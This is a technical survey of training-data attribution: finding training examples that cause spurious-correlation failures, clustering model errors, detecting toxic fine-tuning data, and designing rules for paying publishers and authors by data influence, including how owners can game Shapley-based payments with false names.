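Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.6, which give them weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. A training image that scores +0.05 on the first group and −0.02 on the second has an alignment score of about −0.006, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, its score would be +0.015 and D3M would keep it. Putting all the weight on the worst group is also possible, but it works badly when a model does poorly on several groups.

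Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds and three other tasks. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies faces as young or old, and 40,000 of the training images show young women or old men, while 10,000 show old women or young men. In CelebA-Blond, the model classifies people as blond or not, and 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, the model classifies how two sentences relate, and negation words are a misleading clue. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

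| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice: show a first model's mistakes more often | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR: refit the last layer on balanced validation data | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
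| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Sample all groups equally often | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Cut all groups to the same size | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO: minimise the worst group's loss | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M leads the methods that use the same labels everywhere except on Waterbirds. DFR has an advantage there, because it trains on the validation set, which has 133 images from the worst group. The table gives no spread between training runs, so gaps of a point or less mean little. (An appendix gives D3M 75.5 on MultiNLI instead of 76.0.)

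Cutting the CelebA-Age groups to equal size means discarding 30,000 images. D3M reached a higher worst-group accuracy by discarding about 10,000, and removing that many random images helped less. Its cut-off at zero removed slightly more images than the best number found in a search. D3M adds up the effects of thousands of examples, which is often inaccurate for deep networks, but retraining showed that it chose examples well.

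### When nobody has labelled the groups

AUTO-D3M, the variant of D3M for missing group labels, looks for validation cases that depend on different training data from the rest of their class. For each class, it builds a table of TRAK scores with a row for every validation case and a column for every training example. It then finds the first principal component, the direction in which the rows differ most, and splits the class along it. It puts 35% of the cases in the group with the lower accuracy, then runs D3M with these groups as the labels.

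AUTO-D3M came close to D3M on the four tasks, but it needed a manual step on MultiNLI, where Jain and colleagues looked at several components and chose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

They also ran it on ImageNet, which has no group labels. For the tench, a fish, the main direction separated pictures with a person from pictures without one. For strawberries, it separated those on a plate from those not on a plate. Accuracy on strawberries not on a plate rose from 35.6% to 50.5%, or to 51.9% when people assigned the validation images to groups by hand. For the weaker of two groups of red wolves, which differed in coat colour, it rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, or to 52.4% with groups assigned by hand. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so a few pictures can change these figures a lot.

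AUTO-D3M always splits a class, even if the class has no hidden group. A person still has to look at the images on each side and decide whether the split means anything.

### Single examples

Scores for single examples can help a developer find mislabeled data. When Jain and colleagues looked at the CelebA-Age images with the most harmful scores, many had the wrong label.

The choice of score matters, though, because high-loss examples aren't necessarily harmful. Fazla and Hashemi argue that ordinary measures of difficulty mostly reflect the background in the Waterbirds dataset. Waterbirds on land are scored as hard and waterbirds on water as easy, regardless of the bird's appearance. A developer who deleted the hardest images as probable errors would delete the few that teach the model to ignore the background. Fazla and Hashemi compute separate difficulty scores for the background and the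 bird. They used both scores to choose a tenth of the training data, and training an ordinary model on it improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

Another way to find these rare examples is to perturb a trained model's inputs. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found that under these perturbations the model's answers flip far more often on training images that break the spurious rule, because the model has fitted them individually. Rebalancing the training data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Rebalancing gives more weight to useful examples, a fix that a search for harmful ones would not lead to.

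### Annotated subgroups

A list of 10,000 harmful images is hard to learn from, so Jain and colleagues summarized what D3M had removed. They combined the age labels with CelebA's other annotations, such as hair colour and eyeglasses, and averaged the alignment scores in each combination. Young people with gray hair, old people with a five o'clock shadow and old people with bushy eyebrows had some of the worst averages. Many of the young people labelled as having gray hair were platinum blond.

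These averages are good for diagnosis but poor for deciding what to delete. When Jain and colleagues removed all the images in the five worst subgroups and retrained, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. Removing individually chosen examples raised it to 75.6%. The two experiments removed different sets of images, so part of the gap may come from harmful images outside the five subgroups.

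Dropping a whole subgroup can be worse than dropping only its harmful images. Suppose a subgroup has 1,000 images, of which 300 have wrong labels and score −0.010 each, while the other 700 are correctly labeled and score +0.005 each. The total is +0.5, so dropping the whole subgroup would make the model worse by about 0.5, while dropping only the 300 mislabeled images would improve it by about 3.0. Even when a subgroup's total is negative, dropping all of it discards its helpful images. It can also leave the model with no examples of, say, young people with gray hair.

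Cutting groups to equal size has the same weakness, because it discards majority examples at random. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, while accuracy averaged over the groups fell from 80.9% to 73.6%. With D3M, the average was 81.5%.

Subgroups also depend on which attributes someone thought to label. CelebA's annotators recorded eyebrows and sideburns, but if a model relied on the lighting, no combination of their labels would reveal it. Even with the right labels, a ranking of demographic groups can change with how the groups are combined, as with the diabetes patients.

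### Clusters of failures

Clustering can find kinds of failure that nobody has named. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) proposed InfEmbed, a method that groups test cases on which the model is "wrong for the same reason". They take the reason to be the training data, so two mistakes belong together if the same training examples pushed the model towards both.

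Each test case has a long vector of influence scores, one from every training example. InfEmbed replaces it with a short vector, usually of 100 numbers, by transforming the gradient of the test case's loss with an approximate inverse Hessian. Training examples get short vectors too, and the dot product of a training example's vector and a test case's vector gives the influence score. InfEmbed then groups the test cases by their short vectors using K-means. For any cluster with low accuracy, it finds the training examples that most increase the cluster's total loss, called its opponents.

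Wang and colleagues tested this on X-rays that show a person's stage of bone development. In three separate experiments, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one stage, mid-puberty, and left the test images unchanged. Each time, the cluster with the most serious errors consisted of mid-puberty test cases, and about 80% of its opponents were marked training images. On ImageNet, one cluster contained both vine snakes and analog clocks, two classes that no set of annotations would have put together. Its opponents all showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake.

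Newer methods try to describe the clusters as well. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts. It clusters the model's mistakes by the concepts behind them. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained medium-sized landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain its errors. Someone using only the usual four groups would have missed the role of size. But this method also needs a list of concepts, and it can't attribute errors to anything that isn't on the list.

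### Clusters that mean nothing

A cluster can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 2,000 test cases, and an engineer divides the cases into 100 clusters of 20 that have nothing to do with the errors. About four clusters will still have an error rate of 25% or more, and an engineer who looks only at those four will probably find something their members share. Traditional methods count a group as an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding errors in image recognition, warns that such rules are sensitive to noise. It looks instead for descriptions for which the model's error rises steadily as cases fit them better.

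InfEmbed makes this problem worse in one respect, because its clusters depend on the errors. The gradient of a case's loss reflects both the true label and the model's answer, so the method tends to group cases with the same wrong answer. Low accuracy in such a cluster is no evidence that its errors have a common cause. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to AGNews, a set of news stories in four classes, where their model made 475 errors. Nine clusters had an accuracy of 10% or less, and together they held about 92% of the errors.

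The second-largest risk is a wrong test label. In one of the nine clusters, most of the 139 stories were labeled "science and technology", but the model answered "business". Many were about the profits and products of technology companies, so the model may have been right, in which case removing training data would be the wrong response.

On SpotCheck, a test with artificial images and planted weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best rival. Its false discovery rate was 0.15 against the rival's 0.07, though that figure varied widely. To put the most promising clusters first, Konforti and colleagues rank them by how consistent the wrong answers are and how similar the members are, and they mark down very small clusters. They could judge clusters that matched no known failure only by looking at them.

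### Toxic and biased examples in DATE-LM

A developer may already know what kind of bad data to look for. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods on language models. They hid fewer than 100 toxic or biased examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. Each method then ranked the training examples by their influence on a few held-out unsafe examples. The researchers also tested classifiers that judge whether each example is unsafe without using the fine-tuned model.

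A harder version adds conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The scores below measure how well each method ranks unsafe examples above the others, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one less than 0.01.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
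|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal representations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, which compares gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |

The classifiers' performance barely changed, while that of the attribution methods fell sharply because they flagged many of the refusals. Deleting what they flagged would remove some of the data that makes a model safer. A classifier is the better first choice for a well-known kind of bad content, and attribution is more useful when no classifier exists for the problem.

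The choice of target also mattered. When Jiao and colleagues explained the model's own unsafe answers instead of the answers in the held-out examples, LESS's score on one source fell from 1.000 to 0.002, which is no better than random ordering.

A method that finds the most unsafe examples may not find those that do the most harm. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained without the added refusals. For one source, Llama-3.1-8B gave the worst kind of answer to 86% of unsafe prompts before the removal, 86% after removing Wildguard's choices and 72% after removing LESS's. That favours attribution, but the results are noisy. For another source, the representation method ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing its choices raised the rate from 60% to 74%. Each figure averages five rounds of answers, which doesn't even out differences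 between training runs.

### From clusters down to examples

These results suggest starting with large groups to narrow the search, then using single examples to decide what to change. For example, a news classifier might file business stories under "world". Wang and colleagues found a cluster of 45 such stories in AGNews, many of which mention a country. The rest of this example is hypothetical.

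1. **Cluster the failures.** Set aside half of the validation cases. Cluster the other half by influence embeddings and read the members of each cluster with low accuracy, checking their labels first. Describe the failure in words, such as "business stories that name a country". Then pick out every story in the reserved half that fits the description, without looking at the model's answers. If the error rate there is no higher than for other business stories, drop the cluster.
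2. **Score clusters of training data.** Use the loss on the confirmed failures, with the correct labels, as the target. Divide the training data into clusters and add up the negative and positive scores in each separately, because a cluster with a total near zero can hold many harmful stories. Compare the totals with those of random sets of the same size. Suppose a cluster of stories about trade talks stands out.
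3. **Descend to examples.** Read the most harmful stories in that cluster, along with some helpful ones. If many are business stories with the label "world", correct the labels. If the labels are right but such stories are too common, remove or down-weight the most harmful. This step has to use single examples or very small groups, since label errors become hard to find in large ones. Check the chosen examples against the model's other groups as well, as the alignment score does, so that the repair doesn't create a new failure.
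4. **Retrain to confirm.** Train with the change and without it, using several seeds and the same number of steps. In a third set of runs, remove or relabel equally many random stories from the same cluster. Measure accuracy on the reserved cases and on every other group.

If no training cluster stands out in the second step, the cause may be data the model never had. Konforti and colleagues found that a model trained to tell men from women failed on blond men without a big nose. About 1.5% of men and 22% of women had that combination of features. Scoring existing examples can't reveal the missing ones, so the developer has to collect more of them and test whether they help.

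In the last step, full retraining is worth the extra computation, at least on a smaller model. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways to delete, without full retraining, examples that carried a spurious pattern. One was based on further training and the other on group influence. On all three datasets, the models relied on the pattern about as much after the deletion as before.

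## Choosing the unit for paying publishers and authors

A payment has to reach a person or company, so the unit of attribution needs an owner, whereas a developer repairing a model can change any example in the training set. AI companies already pay for text in several ways, but none of the schemes described here estimates how much a source influenced a trained model.

### What AI companies pay for now

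The largest copyright settlement in US history uses the book as its unit. In July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a deal in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate libraries. *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The payment does not depend on a book's length. Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* adds that the $3,000 is before legal fees and other costs, and that authors and publishers divide it.

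The settlement pays owners for pirated copies, not for training. According to L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), an earlier ruling found that training on the books was fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission, but that acquiring and storing pirated copies was not. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, scanned them and trained on the scans, which the judge allowed. So two novels may have influenced Claude equally, yet the settlement pays only for the one that Anthropic pirated. About 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own. The ruling doesn't bind other US courts, so another court could still decide that training requires payment.

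Other deals pay a publisher a flat fee. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, a newspaper group. They point out that such deals suit only large owners, since a blogger can't negotiate with every developer.

Charging per crawl makes the page request the unit. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a scheme that lets a site charge crawlers a set price for each request. The site can calculate what a crawler owes from its log, but a request is weak evidence that the page was used in training. Removing repeats and filtering left the Common Pile's web text with about one document for every 38 in the original snapshots, so a crawler charged for each page would have paid for about 38 pages for every one kept.

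ProRata, which runs a question-answering service for news, pays by the answer. Its system retrieves articles, writes an answer from them, and estimates how much each source contributed. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) reports that ProRata's website promises content partners 50% of revenue. The estimate covers articles the model reads while answering, not articles it trained on.

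ProRata's agreement in Denmark is also a collective licence, because one organisation signed for members that make up 99% of the country's news industry. The financial terms are not public, and Wührl and colleagues warn that the deal may not reflect the interests of individual journalists. In music, GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, has won a court ruling against OpenAI over song lyrics. A collective body needs one rule for what the developer pays and another for how the members divide the money.

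| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who receives it | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | A pirated copy of a book | The book's authors and publishers | An equal sum per book |
| OpenAI and News Corp | A contract | The publisher | Negotiation |
| Pay per crawl | A request for a page | The site's operator | A price per request |
| ProRata | An answer | Publishers | Half of revenue, divided by estimated share |
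| Collective licence | A contract with the whole group | The collective body, then its members | Negotiation, then the group's own rules |

### Supporting an answer and causing it

Paying publishers and authors for a model's answers requires a rule for which sources count. Wührl and colleagues describe three possible tests: whether a source resembles the output, whether training on it changed the model, or whether the developer used it at all. Resemblance is evidence that a source supports an answer, but the model may have learned the answer elsewhere.

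Suppose the encyclopedia in the bridge example had blocked the developer's crawler, so that only the local-history site was in the training data, and the model still correctly answers when the bridge opened. Payment based on a search for supporting text would go to the encyclopedia, because it states the date clearly. Retraining without each site would show that the history site caused the answer and that the encyclopedia contributed nothing. An article about the bridge's fiftieth anniversary could go unpaid under the search method even though it may have taught the model the date, because it never states it.

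Even finding the documents that support an answer is hard, as *DataDignity* shows with FakeWiki, its set of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Nine language models were trained on the set and then answered short questions about it. Some variants in the set, called anti-documents, keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts that answer the questions. A payment rule based on resemblance could easily reward an anti-document.

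The test measures how often a method places a correct document among its first ten results. The best of eleven text-search methods succeeded on 55.7% of plainly worded questions, and a ranker trained for the task succeeded on 77.2%. When the questions approached the fact indirectly, the figures fell to 12.0% and 17.7%. Across all five ways of asking, they averaged 37.3% and 52.2%.

These figures are also generous as a guide to payment, because the test counts any version that preserves the facts as correct. If one publisher owned the original and another owned the paraphrase, the test would count paying either one as correct. The models had trained on both, and only retraining without one or the other could show which mattered. The study warns that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof of cause, and advises against using the ranking to assign legal responsibility automatically.

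Searching for similar text and measuring influence can also pick out different passages. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books, then used them to generate new text. Their method alters the trained model slightly, once to make the new text more likely and once to make it less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much each passage's loss differs between the two altered models.

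To check the rankings, they trained the original model for one more step on the top passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For the Wikipedia model, when each method chose one passage, a plain word-matching search changed the probability by 159% and their method by 134%. For the books, where the model imitated an author's style, the top 20 passages from word matching changed it by 104% and theirs by 471%. Removing their top passages and retraining also raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those chosen by any rival method, though this check covered only four pieces of text.

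Word matching may be good enough to find the source of a distinctive fact, but using it to pay for a style would often send money to the wrong people. Berdoz and colleagues say the difference arises because stylistic influence is spread over many passages. If so, an author's collected works are a more sensible unit than a page when paying for style.

### The Shapley royalty share

The best-known proposal for paying by influence is the Shapley royalty share, from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. It treats each copyright owner as one player and works out what each is due for a single piece of generated content, x:

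1. **Train a baseline.** Train a model on data that nobody in the scheme owns, such as public-domain text.
2. **Train on every combination.** For each set S of owners, train a model on the baseline data plus theirs.
3. **Score each model.** The utility of S is the logarithm of how much likelier its model is than the baseline to generate x in response to the same prompt:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}.$$

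4. **Compute Shapley values.** Average the increase in v when each owner joins, over all orders of joining.
5. **Turn them into shares.** Replace negative values with zero, then divide each value by the total.

Suppose a newspaper's data alone gives a utility of 6, a magazine's alone gives 2, and both together give 7. The newspaper adds 6 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5.5, and the magazine's is 1.5. A third owner, of song lyrics, lowers the utility by 1 whenever it joins, so its value is −1 and its share is zero. The newspaper gets 79% of the owners' money and the magazine gets 21%, so if the user pays a dollar and the developer passes on half, they receive 39 cents and 11 cents.

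Wang and colleagues also suggest setting the developer's cut by adding the developer as a player without whom every utility is zero. With only the newspaper and the magazine, the developer's Shapley value would be about 3.7 out of 7, or 52%. The developer gets half when the owners' contributions add up, and more when they overlap. Owners with similar material would therefore together receive a smaller share of the revenue.

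In their experiments, the shares were mostly as expected. They trained an image generator on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, without the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and then trained it further on combinations of the four. For a picture in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. They ran a similar test on a 410-million-parameter language model with five kinds of text, each representing an owner. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, a collection of full medical papers also scored well, and European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

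Dividing a payment into shares works badly when no owner's data contributed much. When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands in their logo test owned, the shares came out almost equal. They see this as desirable because no owner gets a disproportionate reward, but the user's payment still goes to four owners who contributed almost nothing. For simple mathematics problems, every kind of text except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value, so Wikipedia would get most of the payment even if its own effect were small. Paying nobody when total utility is below a set minimum would avoid both results.

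Computing exact shares requires training a model for every combination of owners, which is practical for four owners but not for 30. Wang and colleagues propose computing shares for a sample of transactions and applying the average to total revenue, but this reduces only the number of outputs to score, not the number of models to train. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, because noise between training runs would dominate the shares of very small owners.

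### Splitting the logos

The shares also depend on how owners divide their data. Lee and colleagues showed this with the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They measured utility as the average log-likelihood of 20 images generated from a prompt such as "A logo by Vodafone".

They first computed the shares with each brand as one player. Then they split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, did the same with Sprite's, and left the other two brands alone. The images were the same, but the combined share of Google's two groups rose substantially, and so did that of Sprite's two groups. On the Vodafone prompt, Google and Sprite each ended up with a larger share than Vodafone, so a payment system using these shares would have paid each of them more than Vodafone for a picture of Vodafone's logo.

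Lee and colleagues repeated the calculation with the faithful group Shapley value, and the shares stayed stable, as its definition guarantees. The more informative result is that splitting increased a brand's share in a real image generator. The test was small, with four brands and 120 images, and doesn't show how much a publisher could gain by splitting an archive of a million articles.

### Article, author, website or publisher

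A payment scheme has to choose a payee as well as a formula.

| Payee | Best suited to | Can retraining measure its effect? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | One fact in one answer | Rarely | Copies, and millions of tiny payments |
| Author | A style or a body of work | Only for large bodies of work | Missing names and joint authorship |
| Website | Charges for crawling | Only for the largest sites | Platforms that hold other people's writing |
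| Publisher | Licences for whole catalogues | More often than for the others | Money may not reach the writers |

Paying a publisher takes one contract and one transfer, but paying for each article requires a record of who owns every text, and the administrative costs can use up the payment. If a developer divided $100 million equally among 50 million articles, each would earn $2. Separate claims for each work are practical in the book settlement because each claim is worth about $3,000.

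Paying a website's operator doesn't always pay the writers. Sadeddine and colleagues mention a licensing deal between Reddit and OpenAI, although Reddit's users wrote the posts. Wührl and colleagues count at least 26 licensing deals that publishers and platforms made without the creators' consent. A platform could pass on a share of the money to each account, but many shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them.

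Suppose a news agency with no public website writes a story that 40 newspapers print. A crawl charge goes to the 40 newspapers. If the developer removes near-duplicates before training, a payment by website goes to whichever newspaper's copy remains. If all the copies stay in, leave-one-out scoring gives the newspapers no credit and Shapley values split the credit 40 ways, but the agency isn't paid under any of these rules.

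Wührl and colleagues propose crediting the oldest source, partly because paying for every match would encourage people to make copies. That could still miss the agency, since the oldest copy in the corpus is a newspaper's. The date a page was crawled also may not be the date it was published. It is safer to merge the copies into one unit and look up who owns the text. The agency's contracts with the newspapers can then determine who keeps the money.

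For most websites, the training runs needed to detect any effect would cost far more than the site could ever earn. A scheme that pays only for detectable influence would therefore shift money from small owners to large ones.

Small owners could instead form a pool. Suppose 10,000 local-history sites join one, and removing all their text from the training data has an effect worth $2 million under the scheme's formula. The pool divides the money by a simple rule, such as the amount of text each site has in the training data, which gives the average site $200. Only the group's effect is measured, so the split among sites is a convention. Paying by volume also gives members a reason to add or copy text.

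### Paying by influence or at a simple rate

The main argument for paying by influence is that simple rates ignore how much a text affected the model. The book settlement pays the same amount for a standard medical textbook as for a novel that the developer's filters may have discarded. Under crawl charges, developers pay for pages that never reach training and pay nothing for text they already have. Wang and colleagues argue that payment according to contribution would give owners a reason to keep supplying useful data, and developers a legal way to get it. Influence scores could also help a publisher show what its catalogue is worth, but Wührl and colleagues note that better valuation wouldn't give a small publisher the power to make a developer pay.

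Simple rates have the advantage that owners can check them. An author can look up whether a book is on the settlement's list, and a website can count requests in its own logs. According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, claimants have until November 20, 2026 to dispute how the money for a book is divided before the first payments, which are expected the following week. An author could hardly dispute a Shapley share, because checking it requires the developer's training data and a set of retrained models. Two reasonable methods may also give different shares, and the developer would usually choose between them.

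The better rule depends on what the payment is for. If it compensates owners for unauthorised copying, the work is the natural unit and influence is irrelevant, as in the book settlement. If it compensates them for competition from the model's output, the output's resemblance to their work matters more than which data caused it, since a story that closely imitates a novelist's plot may draw readers away from her wherever the model learned the plot. Only a payment meant to share the value the data added to the model needs an estimate of influence.

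Some creators want something other than money. Wührl and colleagues suggest that the people affected first identify the use and the parties involved, then negotiate what attribution should achieve before choosing a unit and a test. Academics may care more about citations, and contributors to an openly licensed encyclopedia may accept public acknowledgement that the developer used their work. Fiction writers may want to be paid for training and credited when a distinctive plot reappears in a model's output.

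For fiction, Wührl and colleagues sketch a writing assistant with two kinds of payment. Every writer whose work is in the training data would get a share of a one-time licence fee. When the assistant suggests something close to a rare element of a story, the user would see the likely source and its author would get a small payment, with a larger one if the user keeps the suggestion. The unit is the work for the fee and the story element for the later payments. Neither kind of payment requires proof that a particular book caused the suggestion, but finding similar plots or characters would need better methods than exist now.

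A rate per work or per use is the more defensible choice for most owners today. Influence estimates are more realistic for dividing money among a few large pools, such as news, books, code, reference works and forums. Five pools have only 32 combinations, so a developer could train small proxy models on each combination several times. Each pool could then pay its members by the work or by recorded use, which members can check.

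## Payment rules when owners can split or copy their data

When influence determines payments, an owner can earn more by changing the units the formula counts, without supplying anything new. For example, a company can register one archive under several names or post the same article on several sites. Market designers call this false-name manipulation. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies it for voters who split their votes among several identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) extends the problem to payments for training data. It is a preprint, and its tests are small.

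### Splitting data that are valuable only together

Suppose Clara owns the English and French versions of a set of legal texts, and David owns the German version. A developer will pay 1 for a model that translates between all three languages and nothing for a model that lacks one. If each owner is a single player, whoever joins second completes the set, so Clara and David each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If Clara then registers the English and French texts under separate company names, there are three players, each equally likely to join last, so each gets 1/3 and Clara gets 2/3 in total.

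In general, if n owners all hold necessary data and one of them poses as k owners, that owner's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). The gain, meaning the new payment divided by the honest one, is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

With two owners and two names, the gain is a factor of 4/3. With ten owners and five names, it is about 3.6, and it approaches the number of names, k, as the number of owners grows. The shell company attack described earlier relied on diminishing returns, but here the data have no value unless every piece is present.

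### Copying data that are sufficient alone

Suppose Clara and David each have a page that states when the bridge opened, and either page is enough for the model to learn the date. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If Clara posts her page under three names, there are four interchangeable pages, each equally likely to come first in a random order, so her three pages together get 3/4.

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) give an example in which one extra copy raises the copier's share to 2/3. They propose that a data market should be "robust to replication", meaning that copying an item should increase the total its owner receives for the item and its copies by no more than a small fixed amount.

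Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, calculated how much an owner can gain by copying data. They assume that data has diminishing returns and that a second copy adds no value. Then the copier's total Shapley value never falls as copies are added, and the first extra copy brings the largest increase. The total approaches the value that the copier's data would have alone. In the bridge example, that value is the whole payment.

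Copying increases an owner's payment because only the earliest copy in each order earns anything, and with more copies the earliest is likely to come sooner. In one of their examples, an owner's data add 3 points on average when they come first, 2 when they follow one other owner's data and 1 when they follow two. Without copying, the three positions are equally likely and the owner's value is 2. With one extra copy, the earlier of the two comes first in half of the orders, after one other owner in a third and after both others in a sixth, so the owner's total value rises to 7/3.

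### Why exact Shapley payments cannot resist false names

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and prevent owners from gaining by using false names. The translation example is enough to prove this, because a rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay Clara 1/2 when she uses one name and 2/3 when she uses two. The result holds even if performance can only be 0 or 1 and adding data never lowers it.

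There are two ways to avoid the theorem's result. A scheme can pay something other than Shapley values, or it can use evidence about which identities and items belong together.

### Banzhaf values and other replacements

The best-known replacement is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other players. In the translation example, a name earns credit only when all the others are present, while in the bridge example it earns credit only when they are all absent. These two combinations have equal weight, so the examples give the same figures.

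| Names Clara uses | Clara's Shapley total | Clara's raw Banzhaf total | David's raw Banzhaf value | Clara's share if Banzhaf payments are rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

With raw Banzhaf values, Clara gains nothing from a second name and loses from a third. Han and colleagues prove that a copier's total falls towards 0 as the number of copies grows. But David loses too, although he did nothing, and the developer pays out only half the money when Clara uses three names. If the developer rescales the payments to pay out the full amount, Clara's gain returns in full. Burnat and Davidson therefore warn against treating raw and rescaled Banzhaf payments as the same rule.

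Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small training sets, where a copier's data look most useful. Under this rule, Clara's total in the bridge example falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she posts a second copy, but David's value also falls, to 1/6. The proof of robustness assumes diminishing returns, so it doesn't cover the translation example, where Clara still gets 2/3 by splitting.

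The copying experiments used neural networks on one forest dataset and two image datasets, with three to five honest owners and one copier. The copier's share under the Shapley value rose in every setting, while the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted copying. Leave-one-out payments also resist copying, but they varied with the randomness of training.

Other designs change what the Shapley value measures. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) uses one utility function to choose training data and others to set payments, because the ordinary Shapley value isn't robust to copying. Burnat and Davidson also mention a method that values data by volume, which resists copying but doesn't address splits or paraphrases.

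### Paying clusters instead of names

Burnat and Davidson's own remedy, the quotient mechanism, decides which items belong together before it computes any payment:

1. **Link similar items.** Compare the submitted items and link any two that appear to be the same. The evidence can be matching hashes, similar embeddings, licence records or a shared source identifier.
2. **Form clusters.** Put everything connected by a chain of links into one cluster. The clusters replace the reported names as players.
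3. **Keep one representative.** Reduce each set of copies to a single item before training the models that determine the payments. Otherwise, ten copies in one cluster would still count ten times in training.
4. **Value the clusters.** Train on combinations of clusters and compute each cluster's Shapley value. (The Banzhaf value or a similar average also works.)
5. **Divide the money.** Split each cluster's payment among the owners of its items.

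The last step, dividing a cluster's money, can undo the earlier ones. In the bridge example, Clara's three pages and David's one form a single cluster worth 1. If the scheme divides the money equally among the four names, Clara gets 3/4. If it counts distinct items, only one page is left, and the scheme needs a fixed rule for who owns it. Only a division by real owner gives each of them 1/2, and that requires knowing that Clara controls three of the names.

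Burnat and Davidson prove that an owner gains nothing from false names under two conditions. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the owner's names together must receive the same share of each cluster as the owner would have received by reporting honestly. Otherwise, the possible gain depends on how much extra share the division gives to added names, how much value moves into new clusters, how much the values of existing clusters change, and the error in the estimates.

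### What the experiments found

The main test trained a logistic regression to sort artificial data into four classes. Eight owners held 60 examples each. One owner either divided its examples among three names or posted copies of some of them under two extra names. The table gives the gain, averaged over 50 runs, where 1 means that the owner earned no more by cheating.

| Payment rule | Splitting into three names | Copying under extra names |
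|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each name | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf value of each name | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Equal payment for each example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value of clusters based on similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of clusters based on source identifiers | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of clusters based on true ownership | 1.00 | 0.96 |

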